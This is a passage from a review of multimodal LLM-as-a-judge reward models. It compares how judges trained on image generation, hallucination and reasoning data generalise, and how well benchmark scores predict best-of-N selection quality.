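MJ1 provides some evidence that training helps on unseen tasks. Its training data covered image generation, image editing and reasoning, but not responses that mix text with several generated images. Its accuracy on those responses still rose from 57.3% to 73.5%. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results on tasks outside the training data, for a judge trained on several tasks together.

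Gains on general answers have mostly not carried over to reasoning, though. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UnifiedReward was 9.4 points more accurate on generated images but only 1.4 points more accurate on text-only reasoning. In Multi-Crit, three judges trained from that model improved on visual grounding by 6 to 17 points, but only one judged every criterion correctly more often than the original model, and the difference was small. Similarly, Park and colleagues' training on planted visual errors barely improved agreement with people on ordinary pairs.

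A judge with a much higher benchmark score is probably more useful, but a small difference in scores may not be meaningful. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight responses, and found correlations above 0.8 between the judges' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of hard visual reasoning questions rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose among its responses. Li and colleagues found no such relationship among their own scoring formulas, but these had much more similar benchmark scores than Hu and colleagues' judges.

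Two of Li and colleagues' formulas, which differed only in the kind of altered caption in their training data, had nearly the same accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). On VL-RewardBench, one scored more than six points higher on hallucination, and the other scored more than six points higher on reasoning.

Li and colleagues then trained a formula on correct and incorrect outputs from the models whose responses it would later rank. When it chose among 16 captions, the share of its choices that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower than for the models' default captions. Yet it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below two formulas that didn't reduce such errors (66.9% and 68.2%). This is another reason to test a judge on rationales from the model it will grade, including pairs in which both rationales reach the correct answer but only one is sound.
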